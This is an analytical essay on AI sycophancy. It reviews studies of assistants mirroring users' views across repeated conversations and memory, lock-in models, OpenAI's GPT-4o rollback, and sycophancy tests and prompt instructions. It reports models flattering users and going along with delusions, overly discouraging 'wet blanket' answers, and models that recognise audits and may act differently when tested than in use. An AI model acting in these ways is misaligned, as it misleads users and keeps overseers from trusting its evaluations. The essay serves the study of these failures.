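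None of these experiments tested whether people's views harden when an AI reflects them without arguing or pursuing a goal. A useful test would compare an assistant that reflects only the user's leaning, one that also reflects her doubts, and one that just says the choice is hers. It would also need a group who wrote down their thoughts without an assistant.

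## Whether mirroring compounds with repeated use

Most of the experiments have measured a single conversation, and many found that the assistant's agreement had little or no effect. Even a small effect would matter if it grew with repeated use. Suppose the manager says she is thinking of resigning, and the assistant describes her choice as "your sanity or this job". Two days later she returns and says she can't stay much longer. If the assistant mirrors this firmer view, she may come back more certain still.

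The total effect of repeated use depends on how large each shift in the user's confidence is compared with the one before. Suppose the first conversation makes a user 2 points surer of her view, and each later one adds *r* times as much as the previous one. If *r* is below 1, her total increase approaches 2/(1 − *r*) points, which is 4 points when *r* is 0.5 and 20 points when *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, nothing in the feedback loop itself limits the increase.

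Mirroring compounds with repeated use only if the assistant mirrors users more as they become more certain of their views or as it gathers more information about them, and if their added certainty lasts until the next conversation. Researchers have mostly tested these conditions separately.

### Firmer statements

In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) tested whether models agree more with people who sound more certain. They took 40 yes-or-no questions with no clear answer, such as whether al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta, and had a model turn each into ten matching statements. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to the questions and statements, and the last two also graded all the replies for sycophancy. Replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher than replies to questions, which scored close to zero. Sycophancy was lowest for plain statements,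 higher for expressions of belief and highest for expressions of conviction.

These steps had very different effects. In the researchers' statistical model, going from a plain statement to a belief raised the score by 0.86 units, and going from a belief to a conviction raised it by only another 0.10. The manager can expect much more agreement if she moves from asking whether to resign to saying she believes she should, but hardly any more if she then becomes convinced. In a loop that worked this way, most of the increase in agreement would come from a step she can take only once. However, each prompt was a single message, and a model might respond differently after weeks of conversation about her job.

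### What the assistant knows about the user

An assistant may also mirror a user more because it has learned more about her. Jain and colleagues collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 American students, who sent an average of 90 messages each. They gave five models ten requests for advice, adapted from Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. Each model answered under three conditions: with no background, with a student's chat history, and with a memory profile that a model had distilled from that history. A reply counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong. The changes in the table are in percentage points.

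| Model | Sycophantic replies with no background | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

For three of the models, the profile raised agreement far more than the full history it summarised. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions may matter more than the information about the person. The length of the history also seems to matter. When the researchers replaced a student's history with unrelated synthetic conversations of the same length, agreement still rose by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. Much of the rise with real histories may therefore have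 been unrelated to the students themselves.

Knowledge of the user mattered more when the researchers measured the mirroring of viewpoints. Students rated how closely two models' explanations of topics such as immigration and taxes reflected their own politics. Adding a student's chat history made no significant difference by itself. But the explanations matched a student's politics more closely, by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, when the model had correctly inferred them. People reveal their views gradually, so this kind of mirroring should grow with use until the assistant can infer the user's views accurately, and then presumably level off.

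Jain and colleagues compared two weeks of history with none. Their results show that history can increase agreement, but not whether another two weeks would increase it further.

In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested nine models on five benchmarks and found that personal information sometimes made the models less accommodating. The users were invented personas with details such as age, employment and personality. For each question, another model compared a personalised answer with a generic one. A score of 50% in the table means personalisation made no difference.

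| Quality the judge compared | Personalised answer had more of it: advice | Personalised answer had more of it: moral disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | 65.8% | 63.8% |
| Hedging and deference | 70.0% | 68.3% |
| Acceptance of the user's framing | 26.8% | 50.9% |

Models that knew something about the user were warmer and more tentative, but when giving advice they were much more likely to question how the user had framed the problem. If a manager said she had to choose between her sanity and her job, for example, an assistant that knew she was anxious by temperament might ask whether that was really the choice. Personalisation didn't change whom the models blamed in moral disputes, and it didn't systematically increase sycophancy on factual questions.

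Debates were the exception. Models defending a position became more open to the user's view in about 70% of comparisons, whereas adding neutral text of no personal relevance had no effect. In a longer test, one model defended its position through ten rounds of objections and gave way more often in later rounds. Knowing the challenger's persona didn't significantly change how often the model switched sides, but it switched more often when the challenger argued from invented personal experience. Kelley and Riedl found the same pattern when the challenger pressed an immediate preference that conflicted with a long-term goal. The manager might therefore sway the model more by describing her worst Monday than by repeating that she wants to leave.

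The two studies disagree most clearly about moral disputes, where memory profiles made several models more likely to excuse the user but personas did not change how models assigned blame. One possible reason is that the memory profiles came with a request to personalise, while Kelley and Riedl gave their models no instruction about how to use the persona. The personas also described people's temperaments, which can give a model grounds for questioning them, rather than their stated opinions, which mainly give it views to repeat.

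### What memory leaves out

Assistants that remember past conversations often save short notes about the user. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested how such notes affect later answers. They simulated short conversations in which a user voiced a misconception about science or medicine, or a principle that favoured the wrong side of a moral question. They then asked a model the underlying question and counted how often it switched from the correct answer it gave on its own to the user's mistaken one.

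On the moral questions, GPT-5.2 did this 5.7% of the time when it had the full transcript. With notes from three commercial memory systems, it did so 18.1%, 34.3% and 41.2% of the time. The rate rose much less on science and medicine, from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%, perhaps because the model had firmer knowledge against which to check the user's claim.

The notes tended to keep what the user had said and leave out the assistant's corrections. With the memory system Mem0, the rate on moral questions was 43.7% if the assistant had supported the user's mistake and 42.1% if it had criticised it. Another system, Zep, kept more of the criticism, and its rate was 24.8% after support and 15.7% after criticism. Mem0's rate fell much further, to 6.9%, if the user conceded the point during the conversation.

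With this kind of memory, even a candid assistant can reinforce a user's view from one conversation to the next. It might warn the manager that four months of savings is thin, and she might answer that she still wants to go. If the saved note includes only her view that she must resign to protect her sanity, the next conversation starts from that view without the warning. But memory can also have the opposite effect, because the assistant could build on a note that she has had second thoughts.

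Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, report a much more alarming figure: a median failure rate of about 97% across 18 models on cases where stored beliefs could bias an answer. They had searched for cases likely to make models fail, and counted a model as failing if even one of three answers was bad. The figure shows how easily a stored belief can sway a model in selected cases, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use.

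### Three weeks of conversations

The loop compounds only if the effects also build up in people. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for this in the fourth of five studies, which involved 3,075 people in total. The first three used single sessions. In the first, 228 participants said they valued emotional support and recognition of their strengths far more from people close to them than from an AI. In the second, a sycophantic assistant provided more of both than a neutral one, but no more useful information.

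In the third, 592 people discussed a personal situation with one of the two assistants and then imagined raising it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic assistant expected to need slightly more effort to be understood (0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough (0.26).

In the three-week trial of 1,364 people, participants chose from 16 topics, and each conversation with an assistant lasted at least seven turns. The researchers designed the topics around possibly unwise actions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that uncritical agreement could cause harm.

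Users' certainty stayed flat or declined slightly over the three weeks, with no significant difference between those using the sycophantic assistant and those using the neutral one. If agreement had compounded, certainty should have risen faster among users of the sycophantic assistant. The groups also did not differ in intellectual humility, roughly the willingness to admit that one may be wrong, but that group reported stronger intentions to act on the assistant's advice.

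The clearest differences were in how users related to other people. Users of the sycophantic assistant were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family. The gap between these preferences was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale. They were also less satisfied with their social interactions, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, although they spent no less time with others. Both differences were about 0.2 standard deviations. Even here there was little sign of compounding, since the shift in advice-seeking appeared early and then persisted. Of the measures taken each session, only feeling understood by the assistant rose, and it also rose in the neutral group, though less steeply.

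The result on certainty is limited evidence against a feedback loop, because the trial's design interrupted the loop. The researchers reset the chat history after every conversation, so the assistant had no record of a participant's earlier views to mirror. Participants also picked from a range of topics, so many of them may never have restated the same view. The trial gives good reason to doubt that a dozen agreeable chats about different problems make people more certain in general, but it can't show what happens when someone returns to one decision for weeks with an assistant that remembers it.

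The shift in advice-seeking might indirectly help sustain a loop. The manager's sceptical sister is one of the few people who could interrupt hers, but if the manager feels she has already talked the matter through, she could spend just as many evenings with her sister and never mention the job. The study measured time spent with others, so it would miss this change.

In the fifth study, 500 people talked briefly with three unlabeled assistants, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic assistant was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Mirroring can compound only if people keep using the assistant, and this result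 suggests that many would. However, people had only three turns with each assistant, so their choices may not predict what they would choose after weeks of use.

The most extreme reports concern people who developed delusions during long exchanges with agreeable chatbots. Chandra and colleagues, who simulated this kind of spiral, cite almost 300 cases documented by the Human Line Project, a support group. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, analysed 390,447 messages from 19 people recruited through that group and contacts in the media. A statistical model in which user and chatbot influenced each other fitted the messages much better than one in which the chatbot only echoed the user. Users' delusional messages had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while the chatbot's effect on users was weaker but lasted longer. The chatbot's own earlier messages contributed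 most to sustaining the delusions in its replies. This is the most direct evidence of a two-way loop, but it shows only that each side's messages help predict the other's, not that they cause them. It also can't show how common such spirals are, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported and a group for people who feel harmed by chatbots will rarely hear from anyone else. Nor is it known how many of these people would have become delusional anyway.

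### From one user to a population

The loop might also run through training. People pick up views from assistants, companies train new models on what people write, and the new models pass those views on. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this process mathematically to find out when it would produce lock-in, in which a belief persists because the system around it keeps reinforcing it.

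In the model, one AI and *N* − 1 people try to estimate the same unknown quantity, and all of them keep taking noisy measurements. In each round, the AI combines its own evidence with the people's current beliefs and announces the result, and each person combines that announcement with their own measurements. The AI gives each person's belief a trust weight of λ<sub>1</sub>, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ<sub>2</sub>. A weight of 1 means treating the other's evidence as equal to one's own, and a weight of 0.1 means counting it at a tenth of its stated strength.

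The people make one mistake, which is to treat the AI as an independent source. Its announcement already contains their own earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence and announces it again. Qiu and colleagues proved that the group is certain to end up stuck on a false estimate if

(*N* − 1) × λ<sub>1</sub> × λ<sub>2</sub> > 1

To see why, we can follow one unit of confidence held by one person. The AI absorbs λ<sub>1</sub> of it, and each of the *N* − 1 people then absorbs λ<sub>2</sub> of that. After one trip round the loop, the group holds (*N* − 1)λ<sub>1</sub>λ<sub>2</sub> units of recycled confidence. This number plays the same role as *r* did for the manager. If it is above 1, the recycled confidence grows until it outweighs any new measurements, and early errors become permanent. If it is below 1, the recycled confidence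 fades and the measurements eventually lead everyone to the truth.

With 100 users, *N* is 101. If both weights are 0.1, the product is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, so weights slightly above 0.1 are enough for lock-in. If both weights are 0.2, the product is 4 and the recycled confidence quadruples on each trip.

With one user, *N* is 2 and the condition becomes λ<sub>1</sub>λ<sub>2</sub> > 1. Weights of 0.2 give a product of 0.04, so almost none of the manager's confidence returns to her through the assistant. For the two to lock in, at least one would have to trust the other's evidence more than its own. If the assistant gave her beliefs a weight of 0.5, she would have to give its beliefs a weight above 2. A pair needs so much more trust because the assistant returns her confidence only to her, whereas in the larger group a hundred people receive it and return it.

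A single user can still become overconfident well below the threshold. If both weights are 0.9, their product is 0.81, and the echoes together multiply her confidence by about 1/(1 − 0.81), or 5.3. She would eventually reach the right answer, but until then she would be as sure as someone with about five times her evidence. This overconfidence resembles hardening more than lock-in does, and it requires much less trust.

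The low threshold for large groups depends on the AI adding up people's confidence. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each source less as a group grows, so the condition doesn't automatically hold for very large groups. If the AI instead took an average, giving each of 100 users a weight of 0.01, the product would be 100 × 0.01 × λ<sub>2</sub>, or λ<sub>2</sub>. Lock-in would then require people to trust the AI more than themselves. Fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human opinion also counteract lock-in, but the model doesn't include them.

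The AI in this model also announces one belief to everyone and draws them all towards it, so it isn't deferential. An assistant that mirrors each user is more like many separate pairs, each with the higher threshold, and would tend to keep people's views apart. Qiu and colleagues similarly say that personalisation shrinks one collective echo chamber into a small one for each user. An assistant becomes less able to spread a common view as it tailors its views more closely to individuals.

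To test whether opinions in ordinary language would behave like the estimates in the model, the researchers used the language model GPT-4.1 Nano to simulate 100 people. The simulated people held opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. They repeatedly consulted an "authority", simulated by the same language model, which summarised all their opinions. On every topic, opinions converged near one end of the scale. Opinions on the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, for example, began evenly balanced around 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and ended at about 0.9. The convergence may partly reflect the tendencies of the language model, which simulated both the people and the authority, and the simulated people had no fresh evidence to correct them.

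Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 real conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. They expected the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in the users' messages to fall. It fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5.

They also predicted that variety would turn downwards whenever a version trained on newer human data replaced an older one. On their main measure, this happened at all three updates they could test. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, the estimates also showed a downturn on all six measures, but only two were statistically significant, and the estimate for the main measure was not.

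The researchers call this early-stage evidence because something else may have changed at the same time as the updates. For example, a new version might be better at certain tasks and attract more requests for them. Their measure also tracks which concepts people mention, not the positions they take, so users who all ask about abortion would look alike even if they disagreed about it.

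## What this means for attempts to reduce sycophancy

Developers who want to weaken these effects usually try to make their assistants less sycophantic. They may want an assistant to make fewer false concessions, praise users less, give more balanced reasons or actively challenge users, and it can improve on one of these without improving on the others.

| Target | What changes for the manager | Hardening it could prevent | Hardening it leaves |
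|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer false concessions | The assistant stands by accurate job-market figures when she says they must be wrong | Certainty that rests on a false belief | Certainty that rests on true but one-sided facts |
| Less praise | It drops "It takes courage to see this so clearly" | Any that comes from enjoying approval | Any that comes from one-sided reasons or from hearing no doubts |
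| Balanced reasons | It gives reasons for staying as well as for leaving | Extremity and certainty that come from hearing one side | Clarity that comes from restating her view |
| Active challenge | It asks why she would resign before she has an offer | Reluctance to consider alternatives | Firmness that comes from defending her view |

### What each target can prevent

An assistant makes a false concession when it gives up a correct claim, or accepts an incorrect one, because the user believes otherwise. Researchers can test for this fairly easily. In PARROT, a test built by Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, a model gets a neutrally worded question and then the same question with a false answer from a supposed authority, so any loss of accuracy comes from the pressure. Fewer false concessions would help the manager if she insisted that everyone in her field finds work within a month, but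 not if the assistant told her three true stories about people who quit and flourished. Chandra and colleagues conclude from their simulations that developers have to address sycophancy directly, because making chatbots more factual isn't enough.

An assistant can also concede too little. Iyer describes a study of GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro that distinguished between conceding to users who were wrong and conceding to users who were right. The models made wrong concessions most often when the user's objection included citations, and correct ones most often when the user simply said the answer was incorrect. A developer who trained a model to ignore plain objections might therefore block many useful corrections without protecting the model from the objections most likely to mislead it.

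Praising users less would probably change the tone of a conversation more than its effect on their views, since praise mattered less than examples or facts in several experiments. An assistant that praises less can also still withhold disagreement. If it replaces "You're right to go" with "This is your decision", it will seem less sycophantic on a test that counts compliments. But in Ryu and colleagues' small experiment, an assistant that withheld judgement raised people's confidence almost as much as one that affirmed their choices.

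Removing praise could even backfire if users take praise as a sign to discount the rest of the answer. Affirmation had a stronger effect on people who saw their adviser as objective, and a one-sided answer may seem more objective without compliments. Praise does matter when it obscures a correction. *The Silicon Mirror* treats this as a separate kind of sycophancy, in which an answer corrects the user but opens with such strong affirmation that a user looking for confirmation would still feel validated. An answer such as "What a brave decision! Do keep an eye on your savings" would probably qualify.

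Giving balanced reasons has the best experimental support, because one-sided facts seem to account for much of the hardening that researchers have found. But someone has to judge the merits of the case, because the reasons should be in proportion to those merits rather than equal in number for each side. If the manager had four days of savings instead of four months, five reasons for each option would mislead her. *The Silicon Mirror* (2026) also counts an answer as sycophantic if it presents a clear fact as "nuanced", or brings up irrelevant exceptions that make a false claim seem partly right.

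Active challenge goes further by pressing the user to answer an objection. It is the only one of these targets directly meant to make users more open to alternatives. The evidence for it is mixed. A questioning chatbot made views on gun control less extreme, but disagreeing chatbots had no such effect in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Some people also become surer of a choice by defending it. When challenge does work, it works by pushing against the user's view, so it is hard to say that it leaves her preference alone.

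### The GPT-4o rollback

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) traces the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy. The company saw cases where memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly.

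Before release, OpenAI's own tests of the update's behaviour generally looked good, and so did an A/B test with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. But none of the tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI had not yet made its research on mirroring and emotional reliance part of the release process. The company trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts, and later said this was the wrong decision. It committed to adding sycophancy tests and to blocking future launches over such problems, even when users like the model.

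Users rate an answer after it has influenced them, so their ratings are a weak check on hardening. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Measuring long-term satisfaction should help detect advice that people come to regret. It may not detect hardening, because someone who is content with her choice and no longer considers alternatives could report high satisfaction a year later.

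OpenAI also planned to let users choose between several default personalities. This would give people more control, but when Ibrahim and colleagues offered people three assistants, more than half picked the sycophantic one. OpenAI's two statements describe how the model behaved and how people reacted to it, but they don't measure whether the update changed users' views or decisions.

### Whether assistants should supply friction

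Some critics of sycophancy want assistants to supply friction, meaning objections and questions that a user has to deal with before acting on her view. The best argument for this is that friction is likely to become scarce. People enjoy agreement, so companies that train on ratings or compete for users have little reason to supply anything else. Lee argues that AI is agreeable because people have repeatedly chosen agreeable AI, and that developers can fix this but users may not want them to. Users may also take fewer problems to friends and relatives, who have traditionally supplied some friction.

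Supporters can add that friction takes little of the user's time. The manager can ignore "Why resign before you have an offer?" in a few seconds, but she may not be able to get her job back if she resigns. The question also leaves the decision with her, and it may raise an option she hadn't considered.

This argument works only if challenges affect bad plans more than good ones. Suppose 100 people want to resign, and 60 of them are right to. An assistant that challenges everyone and talks one in ten out of resigning will stop six good resignations and four bad ones. That does more harm than good unless a bad resignation is at least one and a half times as harmful as a missed good one. An assistant that asks about savings only when they look thin might stop two good resignations and twelve bad ones. Challenging users for its own sake is therefore hard to defend, and an assistant that challenges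 them needs some way to tell which plans warrant it.

Opponents reply that whoever decides which plans deserve a challenge is steering the user. An assistant might ask everyone who wants to leave a job whether they can afford to, but never ask people who want to stay how the job affects their health. The question about money would be reasonable each time, but asking only that question would push a great many people towards staying. The developer might not notice, because advising caution looks responsible.

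Political views raise the same problem. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly perceive a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. These perceptions don't prove that the slant exists, but if it does, an assistant that challenges claims it classifies as doubtful would challenge conservatives more often than liberals, and both groups would be using assistants from the same few companies.

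Supporters of friction can answer that agreement is also a developer's choice. OpenAI chose to train GPT-4o on thumbs-up ratings, and the model became more agreeable, though no one had decided that users should hold their views more firmly. Developers now know that agreement can make users' views firmer in some circumstances, so keeping an assistant agreeable is as much a decision about users as making it challenge them.

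This reply shows that agreeing with users also influences them, but not that agreeing is as intrusive as challenging them. Agreement strengthens whatever view the user brought, while challenge requires the developer to have some idea of which views need questioning. The objection to steering is stronger when the assistant challenges a user's values than when it questions an estimate she can check.

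A developer can also reduce the steering by making the assistant challenge users even-handedly. If it asks people who want to leave about their savings, it should ask people who want to stay about their dread. Researchers can test this by giving the assistant the same case twice, once with a user who leans towards leaving and once with a user who leans towards staying.

### A symmetry test

To run such a test, a researcher writes out the manager's situation, including her savings, her prospects and what she cares about, and makes two copies. One ends with "I'm leaning towards resigning" and the other with "I'm leaning towards staying." Because answers vary, the researcher sends each copy to the assistant many times, always in a new conversation, and counts the reasons it gives for each option.

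The table shows invented results for four assistants, as averages per answer. The last column is the share of reasons that favour leaving when the user leans towards leaving, minus that share when she leans towards staying.

| Assistant | User leans towards leaving | User leans towards staying | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 reasons to leave, 2 to stay | 3 reasons to leave, 7 to stay | 80% − 30% = 50 points |
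| B | 5 reasons to leave, 5 to stay | 5 reasons to leave, 5 to stay | 50% − 50% = 0 points |
| C | 2 reasons to leave, 8 to stay | 2 reasons to leave, 8 to stay | 20% − 20% = 0 points |
| D | No reasons | No reasons | Undefined |

Assistant A's reasons depend heavily on what the user already wants. The test detects this one-sided selection even if A never says "you're right", whereas a count of compliments would miss it. Another copy with no stated leaning would show how much each leaning shifts the reasons. If A gave six reasons to leave and four to stay in response to that copy, a leaning towards leaving would add 20 points to the share of reasons for leaving, and a leaning towards staying would subtract 30.

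The test can't detect a slant that is the same for every user. C discourages everyone from leaving, yet it gets the same perfect score as B. The counts also can't show whether C is wrong to do so. If the manager's prospects really are poor, C is describing her situation accurately and B is offering false balance. C would then be right to mostly agree with a colleague who leans towards staying. To distinguish a slant from warranted agreement, the researcher needs an outside standard, such as a list of reasons from experienced careers advisers or figures on how similar resignations turned out.

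A large difference isn't always a fault either, since two people with the same facts can want different things. Stating the manager's values in both copies removes most of this ambiguity.

An assistant that always answers "This is your decision," as in D, gives no reasons to compare, so a researcher should also record how often the assistant gives reasons at all. A simple count gives a shorter commute and running out of money equal weight, so it would help to have people rate how much each reason matters.

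The result is more reliable with more answers. Suppose the share of reasons for leaving has a standard deviation of 15 points across answers. With 20 answers to each copy, the standard error of the difference is 15 × √(1/20 + 1/20), or about 4.7 points. A difference of 5 points could then easily be due to chance, but a difference of 50 would be clear evidence of an effect.

Even a reliable result on a symmetry test describes only the assistant's words, so failing the test is good evidence of sycophancy but doesn't prove that users' preferences hardened. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, 62% of the ordinary chatbot's arguments supported the user's leaning. If that share was the same for both leanings, the chatbot would score 62 − 38 = 24 points on this test, yet it brought people's choices closer together.

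### A test for political mirroring

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) applies a related design to politics. It uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each question that range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative wording. A version of GPT-5 grades the answers for five kinds of bias. One of them, "user escalation", is language that mirrors and amplifies the political stance in the question. OpenAI therefore counts mirroring a user's politics as bias, even if the model has no political position of its own.

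The grader also penalises answers that dismiss the user's viewpoint, cover one side selectively, state political opinions as the model's own or refuse to engage without a good reason. An assistant therefore can't score well just by scolding users or refusing to answer. Under OpenAI's standard, a model may match the user's tone, but its reasoning, coverage and facts should stay neutral however the question is slanted.

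The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier ones. All the models did well on neutral or slightly slanted questions and worse on charged ones. Strongly charged liberal questions had the largest effect. When OpenAI applied the same grading to a sample of real traffic, it estimated that fewer than 0.01% of answers showed signs of political bias, partly because few people ask politically slanted questions. The test doesn't cover jobs or relationships, so that figure doesn't measure how often assistants mirror users on those topics.

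The five versions of a question also differ in more than the user's leaning. On immigration, for instance, the charged liberal version is about funding for border militarisation, while the charged conservative one is about why the military isn't protecting the border, so good answers would use somewhat different facts. Because the grader is one of OpenAI's own models, it may also miss a constant slant that it shares with the models it grades. As with other tests of this kind, nobody measured whether a mirrored answer made readers more partisan.

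### Instructions not to agree

The easiest way to reduce sycophancy is to add an instruction to the assistant's prompt. In a Georgia Tech simulation publicised in October 2026, telling a chatbot not to simply agree reduced the number of replies that went along with delusions by 73.8%, according to Lee. This is a relative reduction, so it would turn 40 such replies in every 100 into about 10, or 4 into about 1. That is a large effect for one instruction, but it only describes the chatbot's replies. When a chatbot doesn't go along with their delusion, real users might reconsider it, argue back or switch to another chatbot.

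Older models had plenty of room for improvement. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) tested eight models in 16 scripted conversations in which a user's delusions gradually developed. The models tended to perpetuate the delusions instead of challenging them, and offered a safety intervention in only about a third of the turns that called for one. Another AI model scored these answers, so this study also measured only what the models said.

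A short instruction can reduce sycophancy more than an elaborate one. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, compared elaborate reasoning procedures with a short instruction not to accept false premises, flatter the user or validate unfounded beliefs. Seven of the eight model versions were less sycophantic with the short instruction, and the average sycophancy score was 1.16, compared with 1.42 for the elaborate procedures. The short instruction also reduced the severity of flattery about the user's importance, the models' weakest area, by 60.9%. The paper suggests that elaborate procedures give models more room to rationalise agreeing with the user.

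Both kinds of instruction led the models to challenge users at similar rates, so the short one can't have done better by making them challenge users more often. The models had mostly become less flattering or less credulous, but a developer who looked only at the sycophancy score might assume they had become more willing to disagree.

Instructions also differ in what they target. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses two. The milder one tells the model to consider whether a user's claim is correct before agreeing and to point out gently anything that seems wrong, so it mainly targets false concessions. The more assertive one adds some balance and challenge by telling the model to treat the user's claims "as hypotheses to evaluate" and to point out flawed assumptions, missing evidence and stronger alternatives.

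For personal decisions, a better instruction might limit this scrutiny to what the user expects to happen, and extend it to her values only if she asks for help examining them.

Instructing an assistant not to be sycophantic can also make it less useful. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tested models on questions that came with a user's incorrect belief, with and without an instruction against sycophancy. In several cases, the instruction reduced how often models abandoned a correct answer for the user's incorrect one, by up to 6.5 percentage points. But when DeepSeek and Doubao ran without step-by-step reasoning, the instruction moved them from a correct answer, given despite the user's mistake, to an uncertain one about a fifth of the time. These shifts were less common when the models reasoned first. If the manager asks how long job searches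 take in her field, an assistant that becomes evasive is still deferring to her, but in a different way.

### What the system cards measure

In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which describes how it tested the model before release, Anthropic reports that the model was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, meaning answers that are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Reporting both is useful because a model could reduce its sycophancy score just by becoming more negative. An assistant that told both the manager and her colleague that their plans were foolish would not be sycophantic, but it would help neither of them. These results cover only the model's answers, not how they affected people.

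OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of emotional reliance in which the model held long conversations with simulated users designed to be difficult. A higher share of Astra's messages complied with OpenAI's policies than those of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests are more realistic than grading single answers because simulated users react to what the model says. But emotional reliance is a different problem from sycophancy, and the model could comply with a policy on reliance while still telling the manager that she is right to go. Simulated users also have no preferences that can become more fixed, or at least none from which we can learn much about people's preferences.

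Google claimed "reduced sycophancy" for Gemini 3 in a launch announcement quoted in *Google Gemini sycophancy performance across models* (2026). The phrase could mean that the model had become less flattering, firmer on facts or more balanced. Google has since moved on to Gemini 4. Like Anthropic's result, the claim is about how the model behaves.

Results from such tests may not carry over to ordinary use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found large differences between models tested through a programming interface, the usual method in research, and the same companies' models tested in the chat window that people use. In the chat window, ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o and reinforced delusions less, which suggests that companies' decisions affect these behaviours. But the updated models still showed substantial levels of both. Conversations with nearly the same overall score developed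 very differently from turn to turn, so an average can hide a conversation that steadily gets worse.

Models can also recognise when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found strong signs of this in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In these transcripts, the model's internal activity suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had influenced a substantive choice. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A model that recognises a sycophancy test might be more candid during the test than it would be with the manager.

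### Measuring the user as well as the answer

*AI Sycophancy*, by LaMontagne, describes an ongoing project by Sinan Aral, Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that starts by measuring how sycophantic the leading models are. The researchers will then have people use assistants with different levels of sycophancy, and measure how far their opinions shift and how good their decisions are. They will also account for how confident people were at the start and whether they recognise the sycophancy.

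It separates numerical sycophancy, in which an assistant moves its answer away from the facts and towards the user's belief, from verbal sycophancy, which consists of flattery, reassurance and tone. This allows the researchers to test false concessions and praise independently. One-sided selection doesn't fit neatly into either category, because an assistant can coolly give three accurate reasons for leaving and none for staying without stating a false figure or flattering the user.

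The team suspects that the best level of sycophancy varies from person to person. An employer might want an assistant to encourage a nervous new employee but give an experienced manager plain facts. If developers tune an assistant to what each user enjoys, people who dislike hearing doubts will hear fewer of them, and their views may become harder to revise. Tuning it to how well people decide requires a measure of good decisions, which is available for a financial forecast but not for how much someone should value peace of mind.

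Companies could start measuring hardening without waiting for a theory of good decisions. OpenAI already tests new models on a small number of users before release. It could ask volunteers among them how sure they are of a decision before and after discussing it with the new model, then give them all the same relevant new fact a week later and see who reconsiders. Some volunteers would have to decide without an assistant, because comparing only the new model with the current one would miss any hardening that both produce.
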